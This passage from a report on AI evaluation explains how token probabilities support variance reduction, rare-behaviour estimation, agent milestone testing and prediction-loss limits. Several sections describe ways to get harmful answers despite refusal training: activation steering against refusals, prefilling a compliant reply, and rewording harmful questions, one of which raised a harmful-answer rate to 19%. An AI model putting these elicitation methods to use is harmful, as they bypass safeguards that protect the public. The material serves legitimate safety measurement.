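Var(x) is the between-question variance, which arises because some questions are harder than others and another test from the same pool would have had a different mix. E[x(1 − x)] is the average within-question variance, which comes from the model's random choice of tokens. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error of the score.

If the evaluator asks each question K times and averages the answers, the within-question variance falls to E[x(1 − x)]/K. Token probabilities let the evaluator record xᵢ itself with one query, so εᵢ is zero and this variance disappears, as it would if the evaluator asked the question infinitely many times.

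Miller works through a case in which x is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Then E[x] = 1/2 and E[x²] = 1/3, so the between-question variance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Together they make 1/4. For a test of 100 questions:

| Method | Queries | Variance per question | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer | 100 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
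| Two sampled answers | 200 | 0.167 | 0.041 |
| Four sampled answers | 400 | 0.125 | 0.035 |
| Ten sampled answers | 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| Token probability | 100 | 0.083 | 0.029 |

An evaluator who samples one answer per question would need 300 questions to reach a standard error of 0.029. Asking 100 questions three times each also takes 300 queries, but gives a standard error of 0.037. For the same number of queries, new questions therefore reduce the error more than repeats do, but they expose 300 secret questions to the rival instead of 100.

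The saving is probably smaller on real tests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that success rates on individual questions fit a U-shaped distribution, Beta(p, 1 − p), where p is the model's overall accuracy. The model solves most questions either nearly always or nearly never. The between-question and within-question variances then both equal p(1 − p)/2. Token probabilities therefore halve the variance, so 100 questions give as precise an estimate as 200 would without them.

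Sometimes the evaluator cares only about the questions on its list, such as whether a model knows 50 particular facts about a pathogen. Variance between questions then doesn't matter, because the evaluator isn't generalising to a larger pool. One probability per question gives the model's expected score on the list with no sampling error.

### Why temperature zero is no substitute

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero, which an evaluator without token probabilities might do to eliminate luck. At that setting, the model always writes its most probable token. On a true-or-false question, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 would be right every time, and one that gives it 0.49 would be wrong every time.

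In the uniform case, every x above 0.5 becomes 1 and every x below it becomes 0. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is therefore the same as with one sampled answer at the normal temperature, and asking each question again can no longer reduce it. Wang observed a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. When models were compared at a temperature of 0.2, most of the variance was between questions. At 0.8 most of it was within questions, but the total was about the same.

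Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average score. If x is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the model's true success rate is 67%, but it scores 75% at temperature zero. An evaluator should therefore use zero only to learn how the model behaves at that setting.

### Comparing two models

Governments usually want to know how far a rival's model is ahead of or behind their own. In its July 2026 assessment, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond (standard error 2.0 points) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 95.5% (standard error 1.5 points). If the two errors are independent, the 4.1-point gap has a standard error of √(2.0² + 1.5²) = 2.5 points. A gap has to be about twice its standard error to be significant at the usual 5% level, so this one could be due to chance.

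That calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. A paired comparison takes the difference between the two models' scores on each question and averages the differences. If A and B are the models and the evaluator has token probabilities for both, the variance per question is

Var(x_A − x_B) = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B)

The covariance is positive when the models tend to do worse on the same questions, as most models do. If both models' success rates are uniformly distributed with a correlation of 1/3, pairing lowers the variance from 1/6 to 1/9.

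Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference of δ between the models:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (Var(x_A − x_B) + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here σ² is a model's within-question variance and K is the number of answers sampled from it. The two z values set the risks of a false alarm and of missing a real difference, and they add up to 2.80 when those risks are 5% and 20%. Detecting a 3-point difference between the two models in the example takes 969 questions if both return token probabilities, about 2,400 if only one does, and about 3,900 if each model's score relies on one sampled answer per question instead.

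Wang measured these variances for more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, the within-question variance was usually larger than the between-question variance, because models of similar overall ability tend to succeed on the same questions. Removing the within-question variance is therefore especially useful once the evaluator has paired the scores. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an evaluator who neither paired the scores nor averaged many answers could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Doing either lowered this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowered it to between 2 and 4. Wang's figures come from repeated sampling, but token probabilities remove the same source of error on tests where the evaluator can use them.

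An evaluator who runs both models can also use the same random numbers to pick tokens from each, so that two identical models would write identical answers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports that this took up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions across tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The method works for long answers, and the paper's theory suggests that it helps most when the models are closely related, such as a model and its compressed version. CAISI faced that kind of question with GLM-5.2, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that compression had not noticeably weakened the model. The method requires control of both models' random numbers, so it is unsuitable for a closed model on a rival's server. In its basic form it also requires a shared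 vocabulary, which rules out most comparisons between different developers' models.

### What the simple method leaves out

Only adding independent questions can reduce the between-question variance. Miller recalculated the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large. On MGSM, which consists of the same mathematics problems in many languages, allowing for the shared problems almost doubled it. An agency that turns 50 secret questions into 200 by translating them may therefore gain little precision, with or without token probabilities.

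The larger problem arises when the model reasons before answering. Miller recommends token probabilities only for tests in which the model answers without a chain of thought. The earlier model finds the right method in 30% of its chains and then gives the correct answer a probability of 0.98, compared with 0.02 after the wrong method. Its success rate is 0.308, so the within-question variance is 0.308 × 0.692 = 0.213. Recording the probability of the correct answer after each chain lowers this to 0.194, a reduction of only 9%, because nearly all the variance comes from the choice of method. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 at its maximum reasoning setting, so using the probabilities of its final answers would probably have saved few queries.

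### Using the probabilities along the way

The model also computes a distribution at every token of its reasoning. *Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses these distributions to estimate the average of any score that an evaluator can compute from a finished text, such as 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The method relies on a "potential", a number attached to every unfinished text. A good potential is a forecast of the final score.

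The evaluator samples M texts in the usual way and keeps the next-token distribution at every position. At each position, it works out what the forecast would become after each possible next token, and averages these values using the model's probabilities. Subtracting the current forecast gives the expected change at that position. The evaluator adds up the expected changes along the text, adds the starting forecast, and averages the totals over the M texts:

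estimate = φ(start) + (1/M) × Σₘ Σₜ [ Σₐ p(a | y₍ₜ₎) φ(y₍ₜ₎a) − φ(y₍ₜ₎) ]

In this formula, φ is the forecast, y₍ₜ₎ is the part of text m before position t, and a runs over every possible next token, including the marker that ends the text. When the text ends, φ equals the actual score.

The starting forecast plus all the actual changes in the forecast along a text always equals the final score. Replacing each actual change with its expected value keeps the average the same but removes the randomness from sampling that token. The estimate is therefore correct on average even if the forecasts are poor.

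Suppose the model in the example chooses its method at a single recognisable token. The evaluator starts with a forecast of 0.5, raises it to 0.9 if the model picks the right method, and lowers it to 0.1 otherwise. At that token, the expected new forecast is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, a change of −0.16. The forecast then does not change until the final answer. If the model picked the right method, the expected score at the final answer is 0.98, a further change of +0.08, and the text's total is 0.5 − 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.42. If it picked the wrong method, the last change is −0.08 and the total is 0.26.

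| What the evaluator records | After the right method (30%) | After the wrong method (70%) | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is correct | 1 in 98% of cases, otherwise 0 | 1 in 2% of cases, otherwise 0 | 0.308 | 0.213 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.308 | 0.194 |
| Total from the rough forecast | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.308 | 0.005 |

The rough forecast cuts the variance by a factor of about 40. A perfect forecast would give 0.308 from every text, so an evaluator who had one would not need to sample. Real reasoning rarely depends on one recognisable token, so evaluators will probably see a much smaller reduction in practice.

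A bad forecast can make matters worse. Let S be the ordinary average of the sampled scores and D the difference between S and the new estimate. The new estimate has no more variance than S exactly when

Cov(S, D) ≥ ½ Var(D)

Subtracting D helps only if D tracks the error in S closely enough to outweigh the variation it adds. The evaluator can instead subtract only part of the difference and report S − αD. The best α is Cov(S, D)/Var(D), which never gives a higher variance than S alone. The evaluator has to estimate α from the samples. To avoid bias, Re and colleagues estimate it on one part of the texts and apply it to the rest.

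The savings in their experiments depended heavily on the quantity being estimated. Some quantities can be calculated token by token, such as entropy (the average negative log-probability of a model's own text) and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one model's distribution is from another's. Across 56 combinations of these quantities with pairs of models, the new estimate was as precise as an ordinary average over 1.01 to 17.3 times as many samples. Some of the largest savings in this group, 9 to 17 times, were for the divergence between successive training versions of Google's Gemma-2, while the savings for entropy were comparatively small. The method was worse than ordinary sampling on 1.5% of the prompts used for the divergence, but fitting α reduced the typical variance on those prompts to slightly below that of sampling.

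The savings were largest for counting specific phrases. For half of the 3,700 phrases that could be measured reliably in text from GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, the method needed at most 1.3% of the computing that ordinary sampling would have taken for the same precision. It also found frequencies for phrases of seven or more tokens that never appeared in four million sampled texts. But this version scores the rest of the phrase at every position in the text, so using it on a rival's server would require scoring access and many extra queries.

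Most capability tests score whether a whole text succeeds, and the savings for such scores were modest. When Re and colleagues estimated how often a detector would recognise a watermark (a statistical signal hidden in generated text), the median variance fell by 36%. They also estimated how often an 8-million-parameter story-writing model produced texts at each level of a readability score, including very rare levels. They started from an existing method based on importance sampling, which draws rare texts more often and then corrects for the oversampling. Adding learned forecasts lowered the method's variance by a median of 12%, equivalent to adding about 900,000 texts to the 6.68 million already sampled.

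The largest model in these experiments had nine billion parameters, and none of the experiments tested long chains of reasoning. An evaluator would have to learn to forecast success from a partly written solution, which takes many graded examples. The evaluator could collect these examples from an open model before querying a closed one, since a forecast that transfers badly adds variance to the estimate but no bias.

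### When the interface returns only a short list

On multiple-choice tests, Miller's method keeps almost all of its benefit if the interface lists the 20 most probable tokens. If the correct letter is not listed and the last listed token has a probability of 0.001, counting the correct letter's probability as zero changes the score on that question by at most 0.001. If the interface gives only the generated token's probability, an evaluator learns the correct letter's exact probability when the model answers correctly. When the model gives a wrong answer with a probability of 0.6, the evaluator learns only that the correct letter's probability is at most 0.4.

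Re and colleagues' method requires an average over all possible next tokens, and their experiments used complete distributions. An evaluator with only a partial list of token probabilities can adapt the method. When the model picks a listed token, the evaluator replaces the change in the forecast with the average change over the list. When the model picks an unlisted token, the evaluator uses the actual change. The estimate stays correct on average, but random draws of unlisted tokens still add noise to it.

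The variance left over at each position is at most u × d², where u is the total probability of the unlisted tokens and d is the largest difference between the change that any unlisted token would cause and the average change over the listed tokens. In the example with two methods, the tokens that begin them have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, so a list of 20 always includes both and keeps almost all of the saving.

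Entropy estimates lose more when tokens are unlisted. If 100,000 unlisted tokens share 2% of the probability equally, they add about 0.31 nats to the entropy at that position. The evaluator would detect this only when the model occasionally sampled one of them, with a log-probability of about −15.4, so its estimate would be noisy. Rare behaviours are similarly hard to measure, because they often begin with a token too improbable to be listed.

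## Estimating behaviours too rare to appear in samples

An evaluator who samples a model many times and never sees a behaviour can't conclude that the model never shows it. If the behaviour has probability p in each answer, the chance that n independent answers all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n. A thousand harmless answers to a question put this bound at 0.3%, but a service that answers the question a million times a day could still give up to 3,000 harmful answers daily. To lower the bound to 3 in a million, the evaluator would need a million samples.

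### Scoring a chosen string

With scoring access, the evaluator can write a text that would show the behaviour and request its probability. Suppose the text has 12 tokens, and the model assigns each a probability of 0.3 given the tokens before it. The whole text then has a probability of 0.3¹², or about 5.3 in 10 million. The evaluator can learn this with one scoring query, but with sampling alone would need about 5.6 million answers for a 95% chance of seeing the text at least once.

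Other wordings would show the same behaviour, so the result of 5.3 in 10 million is only a lower bound on its probability. If a hundred wordings were each as probable as the one scored, their total probability would be 5.3 in 100,000. If the evaluator also samples 10,000 answers and none show the behaviour, the true rate probably lies between 5.3 in 10 million and 3 in 10,000, which is more than 500 times higher.

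### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can narrow that range by estimating the combined probability of all the texts that show the behaviour. The evaluator samples from a second model, the proposal, which shows the behaviour more often, and then corrects for the difference. Let p be the target model's distribution and q the proposal's, and let h(y) be 1 if text y shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The estimate from k texts is

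estimate = (1/k) × Σᵢ h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x)

The ratio p/q is the text's weight, so a text that the proposal generates a thousand times as often as the target does has a weight of one thousandth. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can generate every relevant text that the target can.

Suppose a target model begins its reply to a dangerous question with "Sure" in 1 of every 1,000 replies and with "Sorry" otherwise. It gives a harmful answer half the time after "Sure" and never after "Sorry", so the true rate of harmful answers is 0.0005. The evaluator samples from a proposal that begins with "Sure" half the time and then behaves exactly like the target. Each text that begins with "Sure" has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 25 of 100 texts will be harmful, which gives an estimate of 25 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.0005, with a standard error of about 0.00009. Direct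 sampling would need about 67,000 texts to reach the same precision.

The method can fail badly if the proposal rarely samples one route to the behaviour. Suppose the model also gives a harmful answer 0.2% of the time after "Sorry", which raises the true rate to 0.0025. A batch of 100 texts from the proposal will contain none of these answers about 90% of the time, and the evaluator will report about 0.0005. In most other batches, a single text with a weight of about 2 will raise the estimate to about 0.02. Almost every estimate is therefore wrong by a factor of five or more, even though the estimates are correct on average.

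An evaluator can calculate q on its own machines and obtain p through scoring access, so in principle an agency could generate texts with its own model and have the rival's server score them. But the weights multiply along the text. If the target gives each token 10% more probability than the proposal does, a 200-token text has a weight of about 190 million, and a few such texts dominate the estimate. The proposal therefore has to stay very close to the target, and the easiest way to build such a proposal is to modify the target model, which requires its parameters.

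### Experiments on rare outputs

Early work used very small models. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested networks with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's most probable output. They picked tokens for which this rate was between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and established the true rates with 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

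Two of their four methods used importance sampling over inputs. Both required the model's weights because they followed gradients, which show how changing an input token would change the target token's logit. A third method required the model's activations just before the final layer, which it split into two uncorrelated parts and recombined as if they were independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that uncorrelated parts may still be dependent, which can bias the estimate.

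The fourth method, a simple baseline, used only the gap between the target token's logit and the largest logit. It fitted a bell curve to this gap and estimated how often it would close. An evaluator could calculate the gap from the two tokens' log-probabilities at a temperature of 1, if the interface returned both. Importance sampling generally gave the best estimates, but it requires access to the model's weights.

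Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied whole answers rather than single tokens in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first sampled five open models 10,000 times on each of 313 harmful questions. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose its most probable token. With 10,000 random samples per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

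To get similar information from fewer samples, they sampled from an unsafe version of each model, made by adding a vector to its activations that made it less likely to refuse. They kept the importance weights manageable by mixing in the original model's probabilities and by switching back to the original model partway through the answer. After the switch, each token is drawn with the original model's probabilities, so the weight stops changing. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure probabilities of around one in 10,000. This comparison left out questions on which direct sampling had found no harmful answers, so it provides little evidence about the accuracy of the smallest estimates.

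Steering the activations requires the model's weights, though Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposal distributions might need only output probabilities and the ability to write the start of a reply. They did not test reasoning models. Their formula extends to them, but each importance weight then includes the probability of the whole chain of reasoning, which a service that hides the reasoning does not provide.

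Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, managed with neither the weights nor log-probabilities. They sampled from a "tilted" version of the target model:

p_λ(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(−λ φ(y))

Here φ(y) is a score for the text, such as its reading difficulty, and λ controls how strongly the sampling favours extreme scores. The evaluator cannot sample from this distribution directly, so they take an existing text, cut it at some point, have the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result according to its score. After many steps, the accepted texts follow the tilted distribution. The model's probabilities cancel out of the acceptance calculation because the same model writes the endings. A service that returns only text would therefore be enough if it let the evaluator supply the start of a reply.

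Dorman and colleagues applied the method to an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it wrote something very hard to read. Re and colleagues later refined this experiment with learned forecasts. Dorman and colleagues compared 4.2 million ordinary samples with tilted sampling that used about as many tokens, and tilted sampling reached probabilities several orders of magnitude lower. However, some of the most extreme estimates changed by nearly 100% when they doubled the number of steps, so those are reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

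The method works best with a score that rises gradually towards the behaviour. Reading difficulty does this, but a working cyberattack may score 1 while almost every failed attempt scores 0, so the sampler cannot tell which failed attempts are closer to working. Dorman and colleagues suggest building a smoother substitute score for such cases. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's internal representations to guide sampling. Its method repeatedly shifts sampling towards unfinished texts that seem likely to lead to the rare event. It samples only from the original model and trains no proposal, but an outsider would need the weights to read the representations.

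### Forecasting the worst of many queries

These estimates of whole answers each cover one prompt, but a deployed model receives millions of prompts, and most of the risk may come from a few of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small sample of prompts how bad the worst prompt in a large set would be. For each prompt, they measured the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour, and converted it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.

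Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests a simple pattern for the highest scores. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ lies close to a straight line:

ln P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fitted a and b to the ten highest scores and extended the line. In terms of probabilities, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. The value of −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5, and the forecast continues at that rate:

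| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 0.017 |

The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the worst of the 1,000 queries had a probability of 0.00003 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 0.017 to about 0.003.

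The main test covered instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. To limit computation, the researchers measured the probability of a fixed harmful sentence for each substance, which took a single pass through the model per query. They used the results from 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base models.

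The forecasts missed by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 powers of ten). A simpler method that assumed normally distributed scores missed by a factor of about 250. Since 72% of the main method's forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the truth, some of the others must have been much further off. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous error for an agency looking for hidden abilities, and the main method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

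Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries produces the harmful sentence when the model answers each query once:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This chance can be high even when no single query is likely to produce the behaviour. Their forecasts of it from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Because the fixed sentence is a narrow target, the researchers also tried scoring only its most informative word, after supplying the words before it. This gave higher probabilities, but it assumes that an attacker can write the start of the model's reply. In a smaller test, they sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku at least 100 times per query and looked for the word anywhere in the answer. Forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5. But these probabilities were large enough to measure by ordinary sampling, so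 the result doesn't show that forecasts of much rarer behaviour would be as accurate.

All of these forecasts assume that future queries resemble the ones tested. An attacker who learns from each refusal would make that assumption false. The experiments also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, far less than the step from an evaluator's test set to a service with billions of queries.

### Low success rates on multi-step tasks

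An agent that has to set up a server or break into a network can succeed in too many ways for anyone to list, and one attempt may take hours. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), used intermediate steps to estimate success rates too low to observe. They divided a task into k milestones, started the agent at the beginning of each one, and combined the success rates:

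P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₖ | Mₖ₋₁)

If an agent has a 5% chance of reaching each of a task's two milestones, it completes the task on average once in 400 attempts. In a hundred attempts at the whole task, it would have a 78% chance of never succeeding. Testing each milestone separately a hundred times would typically produce about five successes at each, enough for a rough estimate.

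When an agent could not pass a milestone, Phuong and colleagues had it propose several next actions, ranked by the probability the model assigned them. A human expert picked the first one that seemed likely to help. If that action was ranked i, the researchers multiplied the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). As a last resort, they calculated the probability the model assigned to every action in a human-written solution. This method requires log-probabilities and again gives only a lower bound.

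In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) checked the first two methods on ten tasks that OpenAI's models could sometimes complete. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and tested each milestone 100 times. When they counted a run as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the milestone estimates were accurate for nine of the ten tasks. When they counted any run that reached the right final answer as successful, the true success rate fell outside the 97.5% interval for seven tasks, and the milestone method consistently underestimated it. The agents had found routes that the milestones left out, even though the researchers had chosen tasks with a natural order. More open-ended tasks, such as debugging a large program, would probably produce a larger error.

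The expert method did worse, and its estimates had little relation to the true rates. Its formula multiplies the estimate by at most ½ at every step, even when nearly any action would work, so an agent that always completes a task of ten easy steps would get an estimated success rate of at most about one in 1,000. Højmark and colleagues note that importance sampling would instead weight each choice by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the expert's guidance.

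One of Phuong and colleagues' tasks had four milestones, and two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each one. Phuong and colleagues put the chance of completing the task in one full attempt below one in 2,700. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) found that what the same 40 failures imply about an agent that keeps trying depends on whether a failed attempt erases the agent's earlier progress.

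An agent with an 8.8% chance of passing each milestone would fail 40 times in a row 2.5% of the time, so the record can't confidently rule out such an agent. Suppose it gets 100 attempts, each at a single milestone. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row and completes the task less than 1% of the time. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, it needs four successes in total and completes the task about 98% of the time. From the record, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated with 97.5% confidence that the chance of completion stays within 1% for up to 185 attempts if failures erase all progress, and for up to 10 if they erase none.

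Even these limits assume that the agent has no other route to the goal, doesn't improve between attempts, and finds the situations it reaches by itself no easier than the ones the evaluators prepared. Højmark and colleagues' results give a good reason to doubt the first assumption. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents' measured capability changes when evaluators let them use more computing, so an estimate of a low success rate applies only to the amount of computing allowed in each attempt.

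### From a small probability to a real capability

Many of the small probabilities in these experiments measure how often refusal training fails. A foreign government may care more about what the model could do without that training, since the rival's own developer can use a version that never refuses. The two are easy to separate in principle:

P(harmful answer) = P(complies) × P(correct | complies)

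A model that complies with one harmful request in 10,000, and is correct 80% of the time when it complies, gives a correct harmful answer with probability 0.00008. The probability is this low because the model rarely complies, even though it is usually correct when it does. If the interface allows it, the evaluator can write the start of a compliant reply and directly measure how often the model goes on to answer correctly.

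The probability of a harmful answer also depends on how the question is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each of 309 harmful questions in 25 ways, much as different users might. One question, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, drew a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 with an estimated probability of about one in a million. The most effective rewrite raised this to 19%. Testing a single wording is therefore weak evidence of what a determined user could obtain. The highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the evaluator should estimate the probability for that wording again with fresh samples.

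*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) deals with this by defining the set of prompts explicitly. Its method needs only text from the model under test. It generates prompts by a fixed random process, keeps the ones that produce the most extreme answers, explores similar prompts and repeats. If three rounds each keep the top tenth and a fifth of the final prompts cross the threshold for the behaviour, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2 = 0.0002. The researchers used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write excessively long answers. The estimates varied substantially with the process that generated the prompts, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in ordinary use.

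A model that rarely succeeds can still be dangerous if attempts are cheap. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved at a success rate of 1.7% or 4.1% if the cost is manageable. At 1.7%, an attacker needs about 59 attempts on average, which would cost $590 at $10 each. The 12-token string from earlier would take 1.9 million attempts on average, or $19 million at the same price.

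Repetition helps only if the attacker can recognise a success. Someone who runs an exploit against a test machine learns at once whether it works, whereas someone following a flawed laboratory protocol might waste weeks. Repetition can also succeed when the model has no knowledge of the answer. A model that guesses a four-digit code at random gives the right one a probability of one in 10,000, and an attacker who tries enough guesses will eventually get in. To detect knowledge, the evaluator should also score several wrong codes and check whether the right one is clearly more probable.

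The target string may also fall short of a working solution. One of Jones and colleagues' fixed sentences names two household products that produce chlorine gas when mixed. A high probability for that sentence shows that the model has learned a common safety warning, not that it can plan a chemical attack. Estimates that rely on an automated judge can also be inflated by false positives. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a behaviour with a true rate of one in a million will appear to occur about once in 1,000 answers.

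Small errors in the reported probabilities also grow when an evaluator multiplies many of these probabilities together. Suppose a server runs compressed weights that shift every token's log-probability by 0.1 in the same direction. The probability of the 12-token string then changes by a factor of 3.3, and that of a 200-token string by a factor of almost 500 million. An interface that rounds probabilities to three decimal places reports 0.0004 as zero, which makes the whole string appear impossible. An undisclosed temperature distorts rare tokens most. If a token has a probability of 0.1% and one alternative has the rest, a temperature of 2 raises the token's probability to 3%.

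Some services also discard the least probable tokens before sampling. The scoring interface may then report a small probability for a text that the service would never write. An evaluator can look for such problems by scoring strings with probabilities of around 1% and checking how often they appear in a few thousand samples. Agreement at that level is only weak evidence that reported values near one in a million are accurate, and a dishonest operator could falsify those values with little risk that sampling would expose it.

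## Prediction loss as an overall measure of capability

Token probabilities can also give a single score for a whole model. The evaluator takes a text that the model has never seen and measures how well the model predicts it, token by token. This score, called prediction loss, doesn't require anyone to write questions or mark answers, and it doesn't top out at 100% as models improve. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public over whether AI companies could use it to agree on limits for the models they build. The figures they published also help show how much a foreign evaluator could learn from prediction loss.

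### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

Prediction loss is the average negative log-probability per token. For a text of N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σₜ ln p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A lower loss means better prediction, and a model that predicted every token correctly with complete certainty would have a loss of 0. Researchers also call the loss cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Its unit is the nat because it uses natural logarithms. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain.

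*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model gives probabilities of 0.05 to "really", 0.4 to "like" and 0.02 to "chocolate", each based on the preceding words, the negative logarithms are 3.00, 0.92 and 3.91. Their average, the loss, is 2.61, and its exponential, the perplexity, is 13.6. Computer code is far more predictable. A loss of 0.76 on code corresponds to a perplexity of 2.1, which is slightly more uncertainty than a coin toss at each token.

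Loss also measures how well a model could compress the text. Arithmetic coding can store each token in almost exactly −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so a better predictor produces a smaller file. This is one reason to expect low loss to go with general ability. To predict how a proof or a program continues, a model has to learn what determines the next step, including the logic.

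Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and each developer has its own. Suppose two models read the same 12,000-byte file of code:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average bytes per token | 4 | 3 |
| Tokens in the file | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Perplexity | 2.14 | 1.77 |
| Total for the file (nats) | 2,280 | 2,280 |
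| Bits per byte | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Model B appears to be much better, but both models give the whole file the same probability. B's total is divided among more tokens. Dividing by the length in bytes, as Bhagia and colleagues did when scoring answers, removes the difference:

bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

Here ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts nats to bits. Either model could compress the file from 12,000 bytes to about 411.

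If developers agreed not to go below a loss of 0.70 per token, B would already have broken the agreement, but A would not have. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, raised this objection on the day OpenAI made its proposal. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a per-token limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for this difference is easy.

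An evaluator can't use bits per byte to compare one model's score on Chinese text with another's on English, because a Chinese character takes three bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding, and an English letter takes one. Two models' scores on the same Chinese text are still comparable.

### OpenAI's figures and its proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of OpenAI's base models on 22 November and argued that all developers should adopt the measure. The losses are measured on a sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of its models' training data. OpenAI has tracked this loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

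The Rupture Brief and Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, report what OpenAI associates with each level:

| Loss per token | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4, and the first productive chains of thought |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
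| 0.76 | 2.14 | Models begin to solve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Further transformative abilities (a forecast) |

Pachocki's main argument for the measure is that benchmarks quickly become less useful as models improve, while loss has remained informative. The levels in the table resemble the loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found for some tasks. But OpenAI matched abilities to levels after seeing the abilities. Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and adds that developers may not be testing for them yet. An agency worried about a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, would therefore learn little about it from loss alone.

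Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by finding a replacement for reading models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Abu-Fadel notes that Pachocki's post did not specify the limit or explain who would check compliance.

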